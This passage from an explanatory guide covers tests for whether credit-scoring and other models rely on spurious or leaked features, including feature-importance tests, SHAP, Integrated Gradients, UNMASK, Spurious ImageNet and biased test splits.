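4. Count the rows with a positive Δ. If the median effect is zero or less, each row has at most an even chance of being positive, like a coin toss.
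5. Call the column significant if the count is too high for coin tosses. With 7,500 rows and a 1% error rate, the threshold is about 3,850, or 51.3% of the rows.

The median of the Δ values measures the size of the effect, and its confidence interval follows from the same coin-toss reasoning. When the count equals the threshold, the test rejects the null hypothesis with a probability chosen to make the error rate exactly 1%.

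Giesecke and colleagues first tried their test, AICO, on simulated data with 12 relevant and 7 irrelevant columns. In ten runs of a classification task with half a million test rows, AICO found all 12 relevant columns every time and wrongly flagged irrelevant ones in 4 of 70 cases. Drop-and-retrain also found all 12, but it wrongly flagged irrelevant ones 33 times and was more than a thousand times slower. But AICO needed a lot of data. Only about 10% of the outcomes were positive, and with 1,000 test rows it missed one relevant column in all ten runs.

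They then tested a model of credit card default, using data from 2005 on 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese card issuer. They trained the model on 60% of the customers and kept 25% for the test. The model combined 100 sets of boosted decision trees and had an AUC of 0.786. Nine of the 23 columns were significant at the 1% level:

| Column | Median effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Repayment status, latest month | 0.150 |
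| Repayment status, the five months before | 0.121 falling to 0.030 |
| Marital status | 0.002 |
| Sex | 0.002 |
| Age | 0.0004 |

A loan officer would look at payment history, and recent months mattered more than older ones. The small effects of marital status, sex and age are also useful to know, since US lending law protects these characteristics. Education was significant at the 5% level among single customers but not among married ones.

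The model used the latest payment amount, even though the amounts of the bills and payments were all insignificant. Masking the latest payment had a median effect of −0.012, with an interval from −0.014 to −0.010. This means the score improved for most customers, which could not happen if the model didn't use the column. The improvement is probably due to a few very large payments that raise the average. Replacing a typical customer's payment with that average makes the customer look safer, which usually improves the score because most customers did not default.

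The same thing can happen to a ratio that matters a great deal. Suppose 70% of applicants have a ratio of 0.5 and 30% have 0.1, with default rates of 20% and 4% as before. The masked ratio lies in between, and so does the masked prediction. The real value improves the score for a high-ratio applicant only if that person defaults, and for a low-ratio applicant only if that person repays. The share of positive rows is

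$$0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.96 = 0.43$$

so the test would call the ratio insignificant, although it determines everyone's risk. With equal numbers of both kinds of applicant, the share would be 0.58 and the ratio would pass easily. A column that matters for only 2% of applicants would fail as well, since the median effect would be zero. A lender that uses AICO on a rare outcome should therefore look at the average Δ as well as the median, and treat a clearly negative median as evidence that the model reads the column.

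Giesecke and colleagues also tested a mortgage model on 46,800 loans from four Los Angeles ZIP codes. Several of its 52 columns were engineered. The current state of the loan, such as "30 days delinquent", was by far the most important variable (0.560), followed by the national mortgage rate (0.006). Counts of how often the borrower had been on time or 30 days late in the past year were also significant. The original loan-to-value ratio, which divides the loan by the price of the property, was not significant at the 1% level, with a p-value between 0.017 and 0.018.

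Masking the ratio alone creates the same impossible rows as in SIS. Giesecke and colleagues advise choosing masked values that stay close to real data, and their test can mask several columns together. For the lender, that again means testing debt, income and the ratio as a group.

### Checking the direction of the effect

A model can rely heavily on the ratio and still use it the wrong way round. The common check is a partial dependence plot, which sets the column to the same value for everyone, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values:

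$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i \text{ with column } j \text{ set to } v)$$

The average predicted risk can rise even if the prediction falls for a third of the applicants, so it is better to use an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each applicant. Hooker and Mentch found that both averaged and individual plots can mislead when columns are correlated, again because the model has to extrapolate. The individual lines for their neural networks strayed far from the true relationship.

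Accumulated local effects reduce the problem by dividing the column's range into short intervals and moving each row only between the two ends of its own interval. Borgonovo and colleagues use them as the basis of another importance measure. For a ratio, the lender can apply the same idea by raising each applicant's debt by 10%, recomputing the ratio and every other column that depends on debt, and counting how many predicted risks rise, fall or stay the same. It can then repeat the test with a 10% fall in income.

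With decision trees, many predictions will stay the same because a 10% change may not cross any of the values at which the trees split. Likewise, under Raskutti and colleagues' definitions, a slope of zero at one input doesn't mean that the model ignores the column elsewhere. Testing several step sizes is therefore better than testing only one.

If the predicted risk falls as debt rises, the model may have learned a real pattern in a biased set of loans, such as one in which every high-ratio borrower had a wealthy guarantor. The direction can also change for a good reason, since someone with no debt may have no repayment record and so be riskier than someone with a small loan. The lender should write down the direction it expects, and for which applicants, before it runs the test.

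### Random columns as a noise floor

Trained models usually give a little importance even to columns that contain no useful information. To measure this, the lender can add columns of random numbers before training and test them the same way as the engineered feature. One random column is a weak standard because its score is partly luck. With 19 random columns, a useless column of the same kind has only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them.

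The phrase "of the same kind" matters because an irrelevant column can gain importance by being correlated with a relevant one, as happened in Hooker and Mentch's forest. A column of independent random numbers has no such correlation. The artificial column that Reyero Lobo and colleagues added to the cancer data was correlated with the real columns, so it is a fairer comparison for a ratio.

Two models trained on the same columns differ by chance, so retraining needs its own noise floor. To estimate it, the lender can replace the ratio with a shuffled copy, which keeps the number of columns the same, and retrain with different shuffles and splits of the data. An ordinary t-test on the test-set losses is unreliable here, as *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that when a column adds nothing, the variation the t-test relies on shrinks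 towards zero. Burk and colleagues' package includes a corrected t-test over repeated splits. They cite a recommendation of 25 splits, each with 90% of the data for training, though researchers haven't specifically studied this correction for drop-and-retrain.

### An order of tests for one feature

For the debt-to-income ratio, the lender could proceed in this order, with the cheap tests first:

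1. Recalculate the ratio from debt and income on every row, and list all columns that depend on either. These form the group. If the ratio doesn't match, find out why before testing anything.
2. Overwrite or shuffle the ratio column alone and compare the predictions. If none of them changes, even with large and varied changes, the model probably doesn't read the column.
3. Change debt or income, recompute the group and check the direction. Then multiply both by the same number to see whether the amounts matter apart from the ratio.
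4. Shuffle the whole group together and compare the rise in loss with that of the random columns.
5. Retrain without the ratio, and then without the whole group, several times each.

In the table, "yes" means an effect clearly above the noise floor.

| Predictions change when ratio alone changes | Loss rises when group is shuffled | Loss rises after retraining without ratio | Loss rises after retraining without group | Likely meaning |
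|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The model reads the ratio, but a new model could rebuild it from debt and income. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model reads the ratio, and this type of model can't fully rebuild it. The column is worth keeping. |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The model ignores the ratio column but uses debt or income. Step 3 shows whether it divides one by the other. |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The model uses debt burden, but columns outside the group can replace it. |
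| No | No | No | No | The model ignores debt burden, and leaving it out costs this type of model nothing. |

The last two rows require more work. If the model ignores debt burden, the lender should train a small model on the group alone. If that model beats a constant forecast, the group contains information about default, and either other columns duplicate it or the main model has failed to learn it. When other columns can replace debt burden, the lender needs to know which ones. Late payments would be a reassuring substitute, but a broker code or a column that staff fill in after default would not.

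## Searching for spurious features that nobody has named

The tests of the debt-to-income ratio begin with a column the lender already has in mind, but the model may rely on a spurious feature that nobody suspects. Testing all 200 columns one at a time is slow, and it can miss the broker code if another column, such as a payment-holiday flag, contains the same information. Attribution scores give a quicker overview. Each score assigns part of the model's output to one column, so the lender can rank the columns and look for any that shouldn't be near the top.

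### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the model's columns as the team and the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction as the winnings.

Take a model with two columns, the broker *B* and the payment holiday *H*. Let *v*(*S*) be the average prediction when only the applicant's values for the columns in *S* are available. The broker's share is then

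$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{B\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{B,H\}) - v(\{H\})\big]$$

The first bracket is what the broker column adds on its own, and the second is what it adds when the payment holiday is already included. Swapping *B* and *H* gives the payment holiday's share, and the two shares add up to the whole difference. With more columns, SHAP averages over every possible order of adding them.

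As before, every old loan from broker 17 began with a payment holiday and no other old loan did. Suppose the model ignores the payment holiday and predicts a 20% risk for broker 17's clients and 4% for everyone else. If a tenth of the old loans came from broker 17, the average prediction is 5.6%. The prediction for one of the broker's clients is 14.4 percentage points higher, and that difference has to be divided among the features.

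To calculate *v*({*H*}), the software has to fill in the missing broker. If it copies the broker from borrowers chosen at random, the result is the average prediction of 5.6%. If it copies only from borrowers who also had a payment holiday, all of whom came from broker 17, the result is 20%. The table shows the resulting shares, in percentage points, for this model and for one that uses only the payment holiday.

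| Model uses | Missing values come from | Broker's share | Payment holiday's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker only | Random borrowers | 14.4 | 0 |
| Broker only | Matching borrowers | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Payment holiday only | Random borrowers | 0 | 14.4 |
| Payment holiday only | Matching borrowers | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Filling in values from random borrowers credits only the column the model uses, so the result describes the model. If the values come from matching borrowers, the result describes the data, where the two columns are interchangeable, and it is the same for two models that would treat the broker's next client differently. A lender that wants to know what its model relies on should use random borrowers, although the model then has to make predictions for impossible rows, as it does when someone shuffles a single column.

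### Integrated Gradients and the meaning of a score

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, suits neural networks, where software can calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. It starts from a baseline *x*′, such as an average applicant, and moves in a straight line to the real applicant *x*, adding up these responses on the way:

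$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

For the applicant whom the lender refused with a score of 0.98, the broker code contributed 2.5 to the log-odds, the ratio 0.8 and the late payments 0.6. A tiny change in any column has almost no effect at that score, because the curve that turns log-odds into a score is almost flat there. Adding up the effects along the whole path from the average applicant, whose score is 0.5, avoids this problem. It attributes 0.31 of the 0.48 difference in score to the broker code, 0.10 to the ratio and 0.07 to the late payments.

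Neither method's scores show directly what would happen if a value changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods including these two, a score of zero does not generally mean that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. An applicant with exactly the average ratio gets a score of zero for it in the lender's logistic regression, although a higher ratio would raise the predicted risk. A positive score also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. If people with no debt are riskier than people with a small loan, a debt-free applicant gets a positive score for debt, but taking out a small loan would lower the predicted risk.

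A search therefore needs scores from many applicants, and people usually rank columns by their average absolute score. This can hide a feature that affects few people. If broker 17 had brought in 1% of the loans instead of 10%, its clients' scores for the broker column would be about 16 points, but the average over all borrowers would be 0.3. Ranking the columns by their largest scores as well can help reveal such features.

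### Planting a feature to test the explanation

Nobody can check whether an explanation has found an unknown spurious feature in real data, because the right answer is unknown. Researchers therefore plant a feature themselves, but it can be hard to confirm that a model uses it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and models to make some features more important than others, and found that some attribution methods were more prone to false positives. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a model could have solved one of the benchmark's tasks without the feature that was supposed to matter.

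In one experiment, researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the species labels with coin tosses, so the birds no longer helped to predict the label. They then altered every image in one of the new classes, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of colour. A model that scores well above 50% on such data must be using the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the part of the image that the alteration affected. None of the five methods they tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of the attribution in an area covering 40% of the image. Random scores would have put 40% there. A lender could run the same test on its own software by replacing the default column with coin tosses, adding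 one column that matches them, and checking that this column gets nearly all the attribution.

The researchers in that experiment knew which spurious signal to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the signal is. They tested attribution scores, methods that measure a model's use of a human concept, and methods that rank training examples by influence. All three were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution scores also sometimes pointed to a spurious signal that the model did not use.

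By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at this task. It proposes a common way to score very different explanation methods on signals the user doesn't know in advance. Like the work of Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that learned a planted signal with those of models that did not. This is a good way to evaluate a method, but a lender looking for an unknown feature has no clean model for comparison.

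A named column in a table is easier to recognise than a blur in an image, so these results may be too pessimistic for tables, but the false alarms are a concern for any kind of data.

### Null models as a control for false alarms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. According to the paper, research on AI models has the same problem. For example, some attribution maps still look plausible when the network's weights are random instead of learned.

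The proposed control is to run the whole analysis on null models as well. These are models that lack the mechanism in question, such as networks with random weights or models trained on shuffled labels. If *T* measures how well an explanation fits and *B* is the number of null models, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b^{\text{null}} \ge T^{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

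The paper's own experiments tested probes, small classifiers meant to extract a piece of information from a network's internal signals. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using any layer of the language model BERT, and did much better than guessing. But they did about as well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better. The probes' success was therefore weak evidence of what BERT had learned. The experiments did not apply this test to attribution scores.

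A lender could adapt the idea by shuffling the default column, retraining the model 20 times and recording the highest attribution score of any column each time. Using the highest score matters because, with 200 useless columns and a 5% error rate for each, about 10 would look important by chance. But the broker code would easily pass this test because its link to default in the old loans is real. A null model can rule out columns whose scores are noise, but it can't show which of the remaining columns are spurious.

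### A good ranking and a poor cutoff

Upendra and colleagues measured how much damage leaked columns do in business databases, and also used Integrated Gradients to look for them. The full test had 20 planted columns, 14 in the main table and six in linked tables. Some copied the outcome exactly, and others were wrong 10% to 50% of the time or covered only half the rows. Some had names that revealed the leak, while others contained meaningless codes.

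The researchers calculated scores for a simple linear classifier that stood in for the real prediction model, which was harder to analyse. For each column, they combined the average score with the average of its top 10%, so that a column with rare but strong effects could still rank highly. They then compared columns of the same type from the same table and flagged any whose score was unusually high.

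In a separate test with just three planted columns in the main table, the ranking was good on all five tasks. The AUC in the table below is the chance that a planted column ranks above an original one. The last three columns give the macro-F1 prediction score before planting, after planting, and after the researchers removed every flagged column.

| Task | Columns | Ranking AUC | Planted columns flagged | Original columns flagged | Before planting | After planting | After removal |
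|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad site: clicks | 33 | 0.911 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Ad site: visits | 33 | 0.911 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Events: ignore | 128 | 0.987 | 3 of 3 | 16 | 0.722 | 0.470 | 0.612 |
| Events: repeat | 128 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 16 | 0.626 | 0.530 | 0.566 |
| Clinical trial outcome | 120 | 0.991 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

The cutoff failed in a different way in each database. In the ad data, it flagged nothing. In the events data, it flagged all three planted columns but also 16 useful ones, so removing them all restored only part of the lost performance. When no columns had been planted there, it still flagged 17, and removing those lowered the scores by 0.10 and 0.07. In the clinical trial data, it missed one of the three planted columns, which was enough to keep the score low. Removing all three returned the score to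 its original level.

With all 20 planted columns, the ranking AUC was between 0.81 and 0.96, and the cutoff caught at most 10 of them. Upendra and colleagues suggest that the credit is divided among similar columns, leaving each below the cutoff. Some misses matter less than others, since one planted column agreed with the outcome only half the time, which is no better than chance for a yes/no outcome.

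In the ad data, a highly ranked column did not always do harm, possibly because the scores describe the stand-in classifier. Columns two steps away from the main table, which hardly affected predictions, were ranked much less reliably (0.40 to 0.78).

For a lender, this favours having people review a short list of columns over removing columns automatically. The AUC values imply that someone who read the top 11 columns in each of the five tasks would have seen all three planted ones. Upendra and colleagues recommend removing the highest-ranked columns as an experiment and checking the real model's predictions before deciding whether to drop them. Their planted columns were all synthetic, so real leaks may be harder or easier to find.

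### UNMASK: proposing a cue and then removing it

Text has no columns to rank, so a search must first decide what counts as a feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, let a language model propose candidates and then test them on the classifier under investigation. Their main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method has five steps:

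1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface cues. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". MNLI produced 625 candidates.
2. Software and a second language model check that the code matches the description, and the software merges cues that largely duplicate each other. This left 172.
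3. A statistical test, Fisher's exact test, finds cues that occur unusually often with one label. The link must hold in two separate parts of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the top 10.
4. A screen looks at counterexamples, texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier still tends to predict the label that usually goes with the cue.
5. A language model rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping their meaning. If the predicted probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier depends on the cue.

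The screen in step 4 compares two proportions, the rate of predicting the associated label among counterexamples ($r_1$) and among texts without the cue ($r_0$):

$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the rate in both groups together and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are their sizes. Suppose the lender looks only at borrowers who repaid. Its model would have refused 150 of 500 from broker 17 and 950 of 9,500 from other brokers, or 30% against 10%. Then *z* is about 14, far above the usual threshold of 1.64 for a one-sided test. But broker 17's clients may also have had higher debts, and the model may have refused them for that reason. Changing only the broker code and scoring the same applicants again would settle the matter, which is the purpose of step 5.

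In practice the screen removed none of the 10 cues on MNLI, and all the filtering happened at the rewriting step. BERT depended on nine of the cues and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, on six. Five of them show the range:

| Cue | Label it goes with | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall in probability | Models that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
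| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. This is true, but the row is weak evidence for it. The probability fell almost as much as it did for negation, and the cue appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

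Film reviews provide a better demonstration. The search found words strongly linked to positive or negative reviews, such as "superb" and "stupid". The test rewrites a review to keep its meaning, replacing "superb" with other praise, so it measures dependence on the particular words rather than on the opinion they express. The classifier depended on none of the 13 word cues that occurred often enough to test, and the average change was under one point.

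The method was less selective on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. It confirmed all 10 cues. Six contained terms for religious, ethnic or other groups, and removing such cues lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 points. A list of the single words most strongly linked to toxicity contained only insults, not these group terms. The cue with the largest effect, 67 points, was the use of derogatory words such as "idiot". Such words are a good reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which of the confirmed cues are spurious.

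The rewriting is also imperfect, as only 94 of 100 accepted rewrites that were checked kept the correct label. When several cues occurred together, the language model removed them all, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of each. And UNMASK can only find cues that fit in a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style. The confirmed cues can still help repair a model. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to reweight BERT's training, which raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test where shared words are misleading.

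### Finding cues in sounds and images

UNMASK starts with cues in the data and then tests whether the model uses them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, start with the model's behaviour instead. They silence each recording a tenth of a second at a time to find the moments that most affect the classifier. Six audio-language models describe these moments in words, and a text model summarises the descriptions from 30 recordings of each class. The method keeps a concept only if it appears in the summaries for at least three of the six audio-language models.

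They tested it on five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings with both sounds and another on recordings without the second sound. Four of the five classifiers trained on both sounds had learned to rely on the second sound, since they did significantly worse without it. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speech for liquids. It described the fourth, wind for birds, only as "continuous sound". The fifth classifier, trained on dogs and clocks, had not learned to rely on clocks, and no clock appeared among its concepts. Some descriptions were wrong, such as "explosion" for dense applause, so a person has to listen to the recordings too.

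A person can also specify in advance where the legitimate evidence is. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, study models that divide an image into 196 patches. They delete one patch at a time, which avoids filling the gap with an artificial colour, and record how far the confidence falls. They then compare patches outside a box around the object with those inside it:

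$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average influence of patches outside the box}}{\text{average influence of patches inside the box}}$$

A value above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. A second index compares the most influential patch in each area, in case the model relies on something small like a watermark. Kang and colleagues found that models with the same architecture differed substantially depending on how they were trained.

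If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, deleting just one changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues describe this weakness for any test that makes one deletion at a time. The index also can't detect a spurious feature inside the box. A lender could use the same idea by replacing the box with a list of columns that experts consider meaningful and comparing their influence with that of all the others.

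### Spurious ImageNet and SpuFix

The largest of these searches, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023), covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for groups of training images that a network treats alike. The network's score for a class is a sum of signals from its last layer. They split this sum into components using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation. One component of the hummingbird score responded to bird feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images.

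For each class, a researcher looked at the 10 most promising components. The software showed the training images that activated each component most, along with an artificial image optimised to activate that component. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Four networks classified pictures of feeders without birds as hummingbirds, and graffiti without trains as freight cars. The researchers gathered 75 such photographs for each of 100 features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. A model's score is the AUC for distinguishing these photographs from images that do contain the object, so a model that ignores the spurious features should score close to 1. The researchers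 chose only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified as the object, so the test is deliberately hard and does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

Their repair, SpuFix, needs no retraining. If $\alpha_l$ is the amount that component *l* adds to the score $f_k$ for class *k*, and $S_k$ is the set of components that people marked as spurious, the new score is

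$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}$$

A bird feeder can then no longer raise the "hummingbird" score through that component. For another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with the original component, and limits that direction instead.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious ImageNet score before | Spurious ImageNet score after |
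|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 used for the search | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair helped the original network most and the others only a little. Even the original network, with a score of 0.763 after the repair, still relied a lot on spurious features, including any that the search did not find.

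The four methods differ mainly in where the candidates come from and in how much work they leave to people:

| Method | Source of candidates | Evidence that the model uses them | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | Cues that a language model proposes | Predictions change after a rewrite | Judge which cues are spurious |
| Audio method | Descriptions of influential moments | Silencing those moments changes the output | Check vague or wrong descriptions |
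| Token-based method | Patches outside the object's box | Confidence falls after deletion | Draw a box in every image |
| Spurious ImageNet | Components of the last layer | Photographs without the object get its label | Inspect 10 components per class |

### Reading explanations as facts about the business

Even a correct attribution score describes only the model, but people often read it as a description of the world. Suppose SHAP correctly shows that broker 17 raises the model's predicted risk, but the broker's current clients are no riskier than anyone else's. A manager who misreads the score might end the broker's contract.

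This kind of misreading is common in research too. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction). In 42.5% of them, the researchers treated the explanations as evidence about the data itself, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

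Wang and colleagues tested how misleading this can be by simulating 81 datasets in which they knew the true effect of every column. They trained the best model they could on each dataset and compared SHAP and LIME explanations of the model with the true effects. On average, both methods recovered the direction of each effect and the order of importance well. But in the worst cases, the agreement between SHAP's order and the true one fell to about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time. Correlation between columns was the main property of the data behind these failures.

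High accuracy did not prevent errors in the models' SHAP rankings of feature importance. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared 10 models whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 columns, the same column ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Wang and colleagues propose treating such disagreement as a warning that the rankings may be wrong. The more closely the models' rankings agreed, the closer they tended to be to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79. Agreement between the models' predictions was barely correlated with how close the rankings were to the truth (0.09).

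A lender can run this check by training several good models and comparing how they rank the features. But the simulated training data came from the same process that defined the truth, and it contained no finished campaigns or leaked columns. If ten models trained on the lender's old loans all ranked the broker code first, their agreement would only confirm that the code predicted default in those loans.

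## Why good test scores do not show that a model is reliable

The lender won't discover the problem with the broker code from ordinary test scores either, because developers usually test a model on a random sample of the same past loans. That sample contains loans from broker 17's campaign in about the same proportion as the training data.

A larger test set would only measure the campaign's default rate more precisely. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the scores, doesn't help because every repetition divides the same loans. Perfect training doesn't help either. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the best possible model for one population can be almost perfect there and still fail on another, though the proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

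*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives two examples of problems that such a test misses. A model trained only on people with black hair becomes less confident when everyone's hair is grey. If hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data and that correlation is reversed in use, the model's predictions reverse too. The first problem resembles the lender's case of a new broker who is not in the old loans, and the second resembles the case of broker 17.

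For example, a lender might have 1,000 borrowers with a moderate debt-to-income ratio and no late payments, 100 of them from broker 17. The model estimates a 20% risk for the broker's clients and 4% for everyone else. With a cutoff of 15%, it rejects all 100 of the broker's clients and accepts the other 900 borrowers.

| | Random test set of old loans | New applicants after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
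| Applicants refused | 100 | 100 |
| Refused applicants who default | 20 | 4 |
| Share of all defaulters refused | 20 of 56 (36%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Accuracy falls by only 1.6 points, because most borrowers repay whichever broker they use. A model that accepted all 1,000 borrowers would have been right more often in both periods (94.4% and 96.0%). The AUC shows the damage better, since the model now ranks defaulters among these borrowers no better than chance.

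The lender may never see the right-hand column. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so if the lender refuses all of broker 17's clients, even a test on later loans will leave them out. To learn that the campaign's effect has ended, the lender would have to accept some of these clients despite their scores.

### Splitting by time and by company

Developers can make a test harder by choosing which records go into it. Caron, Müller and Kriebel (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Bias in Machine Learning*, did this for tabular business data, using simulated data and real corporate credit ratings. The real data had 12,533 observations of 1,702 companies from 2000 to 2016. They compared a random test set with three others: one from later years, one with companies absent from the training data, and one that met both conditions.

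Caron's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Sequential Data* (2025), gives the results for the credit ratings. The scores are macro-F1, so higher is better. TabNet is a neural network for tabular data, and AutoML is software that chooses and combines models automatically.

| Model | Random split | Later years | New companies | New companies, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.451 | 0.420 | 0.369 | 0.316 |
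| Random forest | 0.557 | 0.506 | 0.459 | 0.419 |
| XGBoost | 0.640 | 0.611 | 0.453 | 0.419 |
| TabNet | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.399 | 0.371 |
| AutoML | 0.714 | 0.649 | 0.403 | 0.393 |

AutoML's score fell 45% from the first column to the last. (The thesis gives 58% because it divides the fall by the average of the two scores.) The ranking of the models also changed. A bank that chose a model by its score on the random split would pick AutoML, although the random forest and XGBoost did better on new companies.

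Caron attributes the falls to spurious correlations. These are probably part of the explanation, but the table doesn't show how much of the falls has a less worrying cause. Each company appears about seven times, and its finances and rating often change little from one year to the next, so a model that can identify a company from its figures can repeat the rating from the training data. This is useful to a bank that rates the same clients every year, for which "later years" is the right column to read, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to rate new clients.

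In an earlier experiment in the thesis, Caron trained four language models to judge the sentiment of Twitter posts about ten large US companies. When the test posts were about companies absent from training, the error rate rose by up to 29.7%. Removing company names and words associated with particular companies reduced this increase by up to 52%. The models had evidently learned something about how people talked about each company, as well as what makes a post positive.

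### When the split itself leaks

Test scores from a random split can also be misleading when conditions stay the same, if information from the test rows gets into training. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured how much five common mistakes inflate the AUC. It compared each mistake with a correct version on the same split, across eight datasets, three types of model and five random splits, for a total of 600 comparisons.

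| Mistake | Average rise in AUC, in points | Datasets with a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | 2.42 | 8 of 8 |
| Choosing columns by their link to the outcome before the split | 1.93 | 7 of 8 |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data | 1.52 | 7 of 8 |
| Rescaling columns with the test rows included | −0.01 | 4 of 8 |
| Filling in missing values with the test rows included | −0.11 | 2 of 8 |

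The three mistakes that matter all expose the outcomes of test rows. Target encoding, the one most relevant to a broker code, replaces each category with the average outcome of its members, so a broker becomes a default rate. Sharma applied it to a column of random categories, which can't predict anything, so any rise in the test score was false. In a logistic regression, the score rose 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with about fifty. If a broker has only two loans and one is in the test set, that loan's outcome makes up roughly half of the broker's average.

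How much leakage inflates the score also depends on the model. Copied rows raised the AUC of random forests by 2.55 points and that of logistic regressions by 0.65, since a forest can memorise individual rows more easily. Some datasets already scored near 1 without leakage, which left little room for a rise and lowered the averages. The benchmark leaves out leakage over time, leakage between records of the same person, and columns that stand in for the outcome. Its modest figures therefore don't show how much a column of collections calls would inflate a score.

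### Fraud and customer churn

Oversampling, a standard way to handle rare outcomes, can cause far larger errors. The usual method, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of the rare class by placing each new point somewhere on the line between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours. If developers do this before splitting the data, artificial points in the training set may lie right beside real points in the test set.

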